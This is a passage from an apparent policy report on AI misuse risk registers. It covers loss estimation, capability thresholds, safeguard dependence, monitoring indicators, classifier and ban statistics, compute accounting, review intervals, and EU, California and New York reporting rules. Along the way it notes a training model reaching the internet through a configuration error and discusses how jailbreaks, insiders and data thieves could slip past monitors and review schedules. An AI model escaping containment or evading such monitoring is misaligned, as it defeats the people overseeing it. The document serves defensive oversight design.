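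A computer then picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, the average loss was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower averages partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so cut off its high values.

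The results are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. The average of the human estimates was above the middle half of their distribution because a minority of very large losses pulled it up. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

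Any model of this kind is likely to produce a wide range of estimates. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and under standard assumptions the product could be off by a factor of 3^√4 = 9 in either direction. If one misjudgement about AI pushes all four factors the same way, the product could be off by a factor of 3^4 = 81. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the dependencies takes a lot of work, because even ten factors have 45 pairs that could be correlated.

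Some researchers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another, with a probability for each event under every combination of its causes. But a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2^10 = 1,024 probabilities, and experts would struggle to supply them.

The benchmarks also go out of date. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because the best models solved about 93% of it. They instead used a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. Two out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 3% and 56%. Models also do better when testers let them process more text. A developer that repeats its assessment every few months therefore has to run the latest benchmark and also update its estimates of how scores relate to harm.

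These models are more useful for ranking than for proving that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report an emerging consensus that the field will need several models. Whether models with different assumptions rank the same safeguards in the same order may matter more than whether their dollar figures agree. The models cover only some possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds.

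### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

Most developers use capability thresholds instead of estimating probabilities. A threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the developer adds safeguards once tests suggest that a model has it. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared have such thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, for example, covers a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to METR, Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires measurable risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and the tiers may also include risk estimates.

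A developer can test a model's capabilities before anyone has been harmed and without guessing how many attackers there are. Anterola and colleagues therefore set their lowest proposed threshold at any reliable sign that a model can complete the whole 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. They say this threshold would stand even if their dollar estimates turned out to be wrong.

Some thresholds contain numbers other than probabilities, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects examples. Magic's is a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. Meta's refers to vulnerabilities that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. An early OpenAI framework suggested a threshold at which hackers become more than twice as productive, but the company later dropped it. xAI's is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

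Other thresholds are worded so loosely that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed them. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic said this of its own thresholds in April 2026. Taken literally, its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons would already cover many models, which Anthropic said it did not intend.

Even a precise capability threshold does little to help rank the risks in the register. A customer who uses a model with its safeguards on and a contractor with a helpful-only version can use much the same capabilities, but the contractor poses the greater risk. Capability tests also can't rank an entry about a manager who approves a secret training run. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which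 would describe the model more fully but still not cover who can use it. Thresholds are most useful for signalling that a model has changed enough for the developer to re-estimate its entries in the register.

### Rare and very large harms

Expected loss ranked X and Y correctly because the gap between them was very large. It is much less reliable for comparing two catastrophes, because there is little history from which to estimate their likelihoods. Three years without a mass-casualty attack would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one a year. That record is too short to distinguish a likelihood of 0.09 from one of 0.0009.

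The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $10 million and one costs $100 billion. The average is about $110 million. If a team has records of 100 attacks, there is a 90% chance that they include no $100 billion attack, in which case the team would estimate the average at $10 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to allow for such extremes intuitively. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount. By that measure, X has a 9% chance each year of costing more than $1 billion, and Y has none.

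Estimators can also make the opposite mistake. A scenario that would cost $100 trillion needs a probability of only one in ten million to outrank Y, but at one in ten billion its expected loss would be $10,000. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, so the scenario's rank depends almost entirely on which one the estimator happened to write down.

Money is also an awkward measure for some of these harms. Anterola and colleagues count casualties for biological weapons because a dollar figure would require putting a debatable price on a life. Most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses could not put X at $20 billion if the company was worth less than that.

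A reasonable compromise is to keep a separate list of risks that could cause a catastrophe. The developer could use the definition in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which is roughly a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It could rank these risks by how likely they are to cross that threshold and by how much it would cost to reduce that likelihood, and rank all others by expected loss. The threshold is arbitrary, and a risk estimated at $900 million would fall just short of it. But many small frauds would no longer outrank a possible catastrophe, and an invented loss estimate of $100 trillion wouldn't automatically put a risk at the top.

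### Crediting safeguards

The developer should rank entries by residual risk (after safeguards) to decide what to fix next, but it also needs the inherent risk (before safeguards) to see how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose two entries both have a residual risk of 0.2% a year. The first has no safeguards and an inherent risk of 0.2%. The second has an inherent risk of 20% and safeguards that are expected to stop 99% of attempts. If they stop only 95%, the second entry's residual risk is 1%, five times the figure in the register. The developer should therefore test the second entry's safeguards first.

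There is little evidence on how much safeguards reduce risk. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their models because determined attackers seemed able to get past most of them. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a programme limiting a model to trusted users would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. To check whether a programme achieves this, an auditor would need figures such as how often identity checks accept false documents, which may not be public. Until a developer has measured a safeguard's effect, it should probably lower its risk estimate only slightly to account for that safeguard.

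Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that share a weakness underestimates the risk. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both. But if a shared fault, like the setting that switched off both blocking and logging on Anthropic's feedback platforms, disables both 5% of the time, the share becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%, about six times as much. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 5.1%, while removing the shared fault would reduce it to 1%.

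Safeguards can also fail together without any technical fault, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one can often get past the next. Suppose nine attackers in ten are novices who beat each safeguard 1% of the time, and the tenth is an expert who beats each one 90% of the time. Each safeguard misses about 10% of all attackers, as before. About 8.1% of attackers get past both (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.9²), and nearly all of them are experts.

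Estimators can avoid most of this error by treating each type of actor separately and asking how likely the second safeguard is to fail once the first has failed. Multiplying that probability by the probability that the first safeguard fails gives the correct chance that both fail, even when the safeguards depend on each other. Murray and colleagues similarly asked their experts to estimate each step of an attack assuming that the previous step had succeeded.

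The number of routes open to an attacker also limits how much a safeguard on one route can reduce the total risk. If an attacker tries three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A safeguard that halves the chance of success on one route lowers the total only to about 12%.

Dependence also affects how a developer should spend its money. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list can give the wrong result when risk reductions are correlated. Suppose safeguard A would prevent $10 million of expected loss a year, B would prevent $9 million and C would prevent $5 million, and the developer can afford two of them. A and B rank highest. But if B stops only attacks that A would stop anyway, A and B together would prevent only $10 million, while A and C, which stop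 different attacks, would prevent $15 million. The developer therefore has to compare whole sets of safeguards instead of ranking them one by one.

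## Monitoring between assessments

The estimates in a risk register depend on facts that can change the day after a review, such as how many contractors hold a key or whether a classifier is running. A developer can catch these changes between reviews by tracking numbers called risk indicators, but these help only if somebody is required to act on them.

### Tying an entry to a number

One indicator in the sample entry about a helpful-only model was the share of contractors' exchanges that reach the log. An engineer calculates it by dividing the number of log entries by the number of exchanges counted on the servers that run the model. This engineer shouldn't report to the manager of the testing platform, who owns the entry and would look bad if the share fell. If the share drops below 99.9% in any hour, the engineer on duty has to find out why. If it drops below 99%, contractors lose access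 until logging works again. The developer should set that rule in advance, because a manager who has to choose between stopping paid work and running without a log will be tempted to wait.

The indicators below follow the same pattern, with invented levels.

| Asset | Indicator | Who measures it | Level | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Share of exchanges that passed through the classifiers | Platform engineers | Below 99.9% in an hour | Engineer on duty repairs or closes the route |
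| API access | Time from a biology alert to a human decision | Abuse team | Over 4 hours | Account loses biology help until someone decides |
| API access | Share of banned operators who return within 30 days | Abuse team | Over 20% | Owner lowers the credit given to bans |
| Weights | People who can read the weights | Security team | Any rise without an approved request | Security removes the access within a day |
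| Weights | Data leaving weight storage | Security team | Over 10 GB a day to one destination | Connection closes automatically |
| Compute | Chip-hours that match no approved job | Finance team | Over 0.5% in a month | Investigation within five working days |
| Compute | Jobs that load unreleased weights without a second approval | Security team | Any | Job stops |

Assessors can check a limit by working out what an abuser could do while staying just below it. If the limit is 10 GB a day to each destination, a thief sending data to one destination would need more than 200 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, long enough for two quarterly reviews to take place. But a thief using ten destinations would need only about 20 days, so the developer also needs a limit on the total sent each day.

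A long list of indicators also produces more false alarms, and staff who investigate nothing else will eventually become less thorough. If a developer tracks 30 indicators and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, there will be at least one false alarm in about 26% of weeks (1 − 0.99^30).

An absence of alerts can mean that monitoring isn't working. While the biological classifiers were off on Anthropic's feedback platforms, they produced no alerts there, which looked the same as if there had been no misuse. An easy way to catch such failures is to send a known harmful test request along every route each hour and check that the alert arrives.

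OpenAI has published some response times for monitoring its AI agents rather than people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI designed its monitoring to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In September a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can stop research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. A programme for human insiders could track the same alert, review and shutdown times. It could also borrow OpenAI's proposal to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody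 can edit, which The Indian Express describes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key*.

Developers mostly have to choose their own levels for now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks. The institute hopes to work with industry to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

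### From an alert to a banned account

Monitoring for API abuse usually starts with a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds. A developer can prompt a language model to classify a text as harmful or not, which is easy to set up but expensive to run on every exchange. It can train a model specifically for this task, which costs less to run and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it. Or it can use a probe, a very small program that detects patterns in the main model's internal calculations. Probes are the cheapest, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version. Alerts also come from outside the company, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports.

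People then review the cases that software can't settle. This is difficult because serious abusers are extremely rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people seeking help with an attack. Its classifier catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second review keeps 80% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Abusive accounts | Honest accounts | Abusive share |
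|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 72 | About 100 | 42% |

A classifier that correctly clears 99.9% of honest accounts therefore produces more than 100 false alarms for every true one. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each flagged account would take about 2,500 hours, or five people working full time for a quarter. Making the classifier more sensitive may not help much. If it caught 95% of abusers but wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, the developer would find five more abusers and have 90,000 more false alarms to review.

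Banning every account that remains after the second review would affect about 100 honest customers. The developer can take milder steps: block one answer, end a session, or ask for proof of identity before answering more questions on the same subject. An identity check is a small burden on an honest virologist, so the developer can impose it on much weaker evidence than a ban would require. For the most serious cases, the Forum's list of responses includes contacting the police.

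The results then go back to the register. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in its five biological cases and used the findings to improve its safeguards. Counts matter as much as individual cases because they can change the risk estimate. The sample entry assumed that the classifier would stop 80 in 100 attempts. If tests showed that it stopped only 72, the residual risk would be 2% × 0.28 × 1/2 = 0.28% a year instead of 0.2%.

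In practice, the developer doesn't know how many abusers there are, so it has to estimate how many it misses. OpenAI reviews a random 5% of the activity by its own agents that passes its first screen, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. Sampling works well for common problems, but in the example above, a 5% sample would mean reviewing about 500,000 accounts to find, on average, 0.5 missed abusers. For rare misuse, testers can open accounts, attempt the forbidden task in different ways and count how often they get caught. They may not think of the methods a real attacker would try, so the detection rate they measure is probably too high.

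### Published error rates and ban counts

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifiers that defend its models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). In its January 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against one with them. The classifiers also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. A follow-up a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

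These are rates per exchange, so an assessor can't use them directly in the calculation for accounts. If errors were independent, a customer with 1,000 exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal at a rate of 0.05% (1 − 0.9995^1000). But the errors probably mostly affect people such as biologists, whose questions look dangerous. A developer that banned accounts after a single alert would lose many of these customers.

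Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which gives figures for each half-year, reports 11.4 million account bans in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Appeals upheld | Share upheld | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | Anthropic, August 2025 |
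| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have judged appeals more generously, but the counts alone don't show which. According to IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), Anthropic gives no full breakdown of its reasons for bans, and some users complain that it rejected their appeals without citing a specific rule.

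The number of wrongful bans is very uncertain. If Anthropic corrected all its mistakes on appeal, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of the total. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the figure would be about 1.2 million. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since someone who creates fake accounts by the thousand has little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

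Changes in method also make the series hard to compare over time. The two 2025 editions describe bans for breaches of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions also include breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Anthropic's reports of child abuse material to the US clearing house rose from 613 items in the first half of 2025 to 15,079 reports a year later, but its detection methods changed too. At first Anthropic only compared uploads with known images. By 2026 it also had a classifier for new material, which accounted for 2,018 of the reports. When a developer changes a detector, it should run the old one alongside the new one for a while, or it won't know whether a rise in reports comes from more misuse or better detection.

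A ban count also doesn't measure how much misuse the developer stopped, because an operator who keeps returning, like the one in the chikungunya case, can add a ban each time. Taking down that operator's relay networks didn't keep it out either, according to *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026).

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. That is between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion for January to September, according to the Russian trade site Sostav, in *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*. Anthropic says that detecting and blocking these customers takes time, and that they keep paying in the meantime. The violations include resale and use from unsupported countries,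 so the figure is little help in judging misuse for weapons or hacking. But it does measure what got past the safeguards for a while, which a ban count can't.

Base rates also differ widely between entries. If 5% of the 10 million accounts in the earlier example broke the rules, the same classifier would correctly flag 450,000 of them and wrongly flag about 9,500 others. About 98% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.9% for the rare attackers. A developer can therefore automate much of its action against resellers but may still need people to review every biology case.

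OpenAI's threat reports are less useful for this kind of calculation. The News International's *‘From dating scams to fake lawyers’* describes the February 2026 report case by case, including a cluster of accounts used to run a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, but gives no total number of bans.

### Accounting for chip-hours

To look for unapproved jobs on its own cluster, a developer can use much the same subtraction that nuclear operators use for plutonium:

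unexplained chip-hours = metered chip-hours − approved jobs − recorded idle time and maintenance

A cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (720 hours). If 2% of that is unexplained, 1.44 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, it could have done 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and the unexplained time would amount to 1.44 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^24 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so one month's unexplained time would be enough for about a tenth of that.

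Most of a gap like this is likely to have an innocent explanation. Teams reserve chips and leave them idle, jobs crash and restart, engineers test new hardware, and people charge work to closed projects. Power readings from each chip help explain the gap, because an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one. The finance team should get those readings directly, since an engineer who can edit the job scheduler's records could use that access to hide a job.

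Suppose investigators trace 1.1 million of the chip-hours to idle reservations, 250,000 to restarts and 60,000 to hardware tests. That explains 98% of the gap and leaves 30,000 chip-hours, which is too little for a large secret training run but enough for about 700 of the 42-chip-hour jobs that could remove a model's refusals. The table therefore has a second compute indicator for who loads the weights.

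Researchers who study workload classification try to infer what chips are doing without reading the code or data. In 2022 a team at MIT released labelled records of processor and memory use from its own cluster, so that others could build programs to recognise different kinds of AI job. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud companies could identify very large training runs partly from information they already hold.

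Training a model and serving it to customers produce different physical signals. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data, while the load from answering customers rises and falls with demand and needs less communication across the cluster. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, blurs the distinction because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Someone who wants to hide a training run could also slow it down or break it up. Monitors cannot tell from power readings whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusals or improves a customer service bot.

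A cloud company that has promised not to look inside its customers' jobs may have no better option than classifying them by how the chips behave. A developer can read the code on its own cluster and record which weights each job loads, so classification is mainly useful to it as a check on labels. If a manager approved a job as "customer traffic" but its chips behave as though they are training a model, someone should inspect the job.

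### What monitoring misses

Logs contain customers' private conversations, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that access controls without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate when users handle sensitive or classified information. That is reasonable, but the developer then has to raise the residual risk in its register. In the sample entry, removing log review doubles the residual risk from 0.2% to 2% × 1/5 = 0.4% a year.

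Customers with zero data retention present a similar problem. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, and the provider could keep the score and the time while deleting the text. But the provider couldn't search the exchanges later, the way Anthropic did for its feedback platforms. A developer that requires retention may lose customers, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi mentions data-retention issues with Fable among Anthropic's commercial difficulties in the third quarter of 2026.

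One proposed answer is to analyse conversations without showing them to people. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude summarises conversations, leaves out identifying details and groups similar summaries for analysts to view. Grouping also helps detect misuse that an operator splits across accounts, which the Forum lists as a weakness of classifiers that simply ask a language model. Anthropic said that Clio had found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam with similar prompts, although no single conversation looked like abuse. To protect privacy, Clio hides groups below a minimum size, so it is badly suited to finding one person who is working on a weapon.

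A developer could encrypt full conversations and require two people to approve opening any of them after an alert. Reviewers could then investigate a suspect without being able to browse everyone else's messages. Developers could also compare lists of banned customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries the lists have in common. This method finds only exact matches, such as a shared card number, so it would miss a banned operator using new identities.

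None of this works for models that people have downloaded. The developer can still search malware and public forums for signs of its model, and test what the best freely downloadable models can do. Even a developer that publishes no weights should include the results of those tests among its indicators. If a freely downloadable model can do what the developer's classifier blocks, the classifier still stops misuse of the developer's own service, but it prevents less harm overall than estimated in the register.

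### What Measure 3.5 of the EU Code asks

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls this work post-market monitoring. Under Measure 3.5, developers that sign the Code gather information to judge whether a model's risks are still acceptable and whether they need to update the report they give the EU's AI Office. They also make their best efforts to collect evidence on when their models might reach the next risk tier. A developer that builds its own products on the model also has to monitor it in those products.

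The Code lists eleven example methods, which developers must take into account but needn't all adopt:

- **From users and the public:** feedback from end users, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, and regular talks with the people affected.
- **From researchers and open sources:** community tests and public leaderboards, searches of software repositories, malware and forums, and support for independent scientific study.
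- **From the developer's own systems:** privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata, records of broken use restrictions and the incidents that followed, and monitoring of things outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

Developers have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. This doesn't apply to models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The developer can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't train on the evaluators' exchanges with the model without their permission. The developer should include these evaluators when it counts the people with helpful-only access.

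Measure 3.5 sets no alert levels or response times. It applies only once a model is on the market, so it doesn't cover employees' use of an unreleased model. Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests throughout a model's development, but these test the model's capabilities and won't reveal how staff are using it.

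## When to reassess: fixed dates and triggering events

Monitoring detects only the problems a developer has thought to measure, so the developer also has to review the whole register periodically. How often it should do so depends mainly on how long misuse could otherwise continue.

### How the interval affects the length of misuse

Suppose misuse starts at a random time, reviews take place every T months, and each review detects the misuse with probability p. The next review is on average T/2 months away. It takes 1/p reviews on average to detect the misuse, so the misuse continues for another 1/p − 1 intervals after that first review:

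average duration = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If quarterly reviews each have a 50% chance of detecting misuse, it lasts 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5 months on average. If yearly reviews each have a 90% chance, it lasts 12 × (1.11 − 0.5) = 7.3 months on average. Quarterly reviews would need only a 34% chance of detection each to match the yearly ones.

This comparison may make the quarterly schedule look better than it is, because four reviews with a 50% chance may take more effort than one with a 90% chance. If the developer instead splits the yearly effort into four smaller reviews that together are as likely to detect the misuse as the one large review, each has a 44% chance of detection (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), and the average duration is 5.4 months. Twelve monthly reviews with the same total effort would each have a 17% chance and give an average of 5.2 months. Going from yearly to quarterly reviews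 therefore shortens the average duration by almost two months, while going from quarterly to monthly shortens it by about four days. Every review also requires some work regardless of its size, such as collecting records and getting managers to sign off, so a full review every month would probably do worse than a quarterly one.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that misuse continues until a review detects it, that it starts at a time unrelated to the review dates, that every review has the same chance of detecting it, and that successive reviews are independent.

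The most doubtful assumption is that reviews are independent, because reviewers tend to work from the same register and logs each time. Suppose half of all misuse follows routes where a review has a 90% chance of detecting it, and the other half follows routes where the chance is 10%. A review still detects 50% of new misuse, but with quarterly reviews the average duration is 3 × (0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 − 0.5) = 15.2 months, more than three times the original figure. If reviewers can't see a route at all, reviews never end the misuse on it. Anthropic's feedback platforms were such a route in February, and repeating the same assessment in May would have missed them again. Reviews could be made more independent by changing the starting point, for example by starting one from the list of staff and contractors and the next from server traffic.

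Insiders also know the review dates. Someone who starts the day after a review has a full interval before the next one, which raises the average time to detection from T(1/p − 1/2) to T/p, or from 4.5 months to 6 in the quarterly example. An insider could also stop a week before each review and start again afterwards. Reviews at completely random dates, averaging one every three months, would also take an average of 6 months to detect misuse, but the insider would have no safe time to act.

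Misuse can also start and end between reviews. An insider who misuses a model for two weeks has about a 15% chance of overlapping with a quarterly review date. If each review catches half of the misuse under way at the time, the chance of detection is about 8%. Reviewers can largely fix this by reading the logs for the whole quarter, as long as the insider can't edit them.

Theft of model weights may take only minutes, so for this risk the formula is useful only for measuring how long a weakness, such as a storage server that allows unlimited downloads, goes unfixed.

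### Capability growth between reviews

An assessment also goes out of date because models improve. One common measure of their ability is the length of task they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. If this length doubles every four months, which is close to several estimates from 2026, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) after t months.

| Age of the assessment | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
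|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

These factors suggest how much margin a finding needs. If a developer's danger threshold is the ability to complete ten-hour tasks, its best model today should not manage tasks longer than about six hours (10/1.7) for a finding of "below the threshold" to stay true for three months. For the finding to last a year, the limit is 75 minutes (10/8).

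A model that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, because it might still fail at the one step that matters in an attack, or an earlier model might already have been dangerous enough. Capability also grows unevenly inside a company. A model with fixed weights improves only when the developer gives it better tools or more compute for each answer, and the larger jumps come with new models. A three-month-old assessment may still be good until the day staff get the next model, and then be badly out of date. This is a strong reason to reassess when a new model arrives instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.

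### Dates and triggers in the EU Code

Developers that sign the EU Code have to keep two documents up to date. The Framework describes how the developer manages serious risks across all its models. A Model Report argues that the risks from one model are acceptable.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Measure 1.3) requires a developer to assess its Framework every 12 months from the date it puts the model on the market. The developer must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined, or will seriously undermine, the Framework or its own adherence to it. Examples include a major change in how it develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and safeguards that have become much less effective. The assessment covers whether the Framework will still be adequate over the next 12 months and whether the developer has breached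 it. Reviewing past breaches is particularly useful for detecting misuse by leaders, because the review should include any rule they waived, even if no harm resulted.

Measure 7.6 covers Model Reports. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the grounds for an update include material changes in:

- the model's capabilities or tools
- how people use the model
- the evidence, such as a better test that shows the old one was misleading

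Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for reassessment, even if they involve a similar model at another company. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time", with no fixed number of days.

For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions:

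- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances (roughly, what it has the tools and access to do) haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market within a month.
- The model is at least as safe, for each identified risk, as one that the developer has already assessed.

The exception for unchanged models could be a problem for a misuse assessment, because it depends only on the model and not on who has access to it. The model could stay the same while the number of contractors with helpful-only access rises from 40 to 400. The developer should still update its report, since the way people use the model has changed, but this depends on someone at the company noticing the change and judging it material. The six-month rule also rarely matters to a developer that releases a stronger model every four or five months, because each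 release needs a full assessment and a new report anyway, and the older models may no longer count among the company's most capable.

### Whether SB 53 requires quarterly assessments

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which they can set without the office's approval as long as they notify it in writing.

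Read literally, the provision requires developers to send summaries, not to carry out an assessment every quarter. "Any assessment" covers only assessments the developer has made, so a developer that made none in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise. Lawmakers could have required an assessment every three months, just as they required developers to review their published frameworks at least once a year.

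The developer still has to do assessments. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews those assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, and the developer must comply with that framework. The duty to assess therefore comes mainly from the framework, and the developer largely decides how often to do it. A company that promised one assessment a year in its framework could probably send one substantial summary a year without breaking the law.

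Delaney and colleagues read SB 53 as requiring developers to report on internal risk every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. A regulator could argue that a three-month schedule makes little sense unless legislators expected something new to report each time. Delaney and colleagues recommend a quarterly report even if it closely resembles the last one, which is good advice but more than the law clearly requires.

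A developer that resends an old summary takes some legal risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Reporting "no change" when the developer knows its new internal model is much better at hacking could well be misleading. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't compare one quarter's summary with the last.

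SB 53 also covers only some human misuse. It counts a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an employee who personally directs an internal model through an attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage results. The law does cover an employee who gets expert-level help with a biological weapon, if the likely harm is large enough. A company that built its risk register from the statute would leave out the security tester who sold a browser flaw to criminals.

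SB 53 also does not count giving a model to outsiders as deployment if the main purpose is to let them develop or evaluate it. A developer would therefore probably not have to publish a transparency report when it gives a vendor's testers new access, even though such access was the weak point in Anthropic's case.

### New York's stricter schedule

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats most of the California text, including the words "any assessment", but a developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The law firm Davis Polk reads the Act the same way. The department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

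The same doubt about "any assessment" applies in New York, but a developer would have a harder time using it because the office can refuse a yearly schedule and write further reporting rules. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, for which these fines are small, so the office's power to question a schedule will probably matter more.

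### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU Code and the two state laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. The table applies them to four examples.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model causes serious, irreversible disruption to a power grid | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm meets the law's definition of a catastrophe | 72 hours, on the same condition |
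| Outsider steals model weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Outsider steals model weights and this leads to an injury | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Customer uses a model to help kill one person | 10 days | No report | No report |

The Code gives developers 15 days to make a first report of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. After any first report, the developer has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York also require developers to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York this notice doesn't replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*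 (2026).

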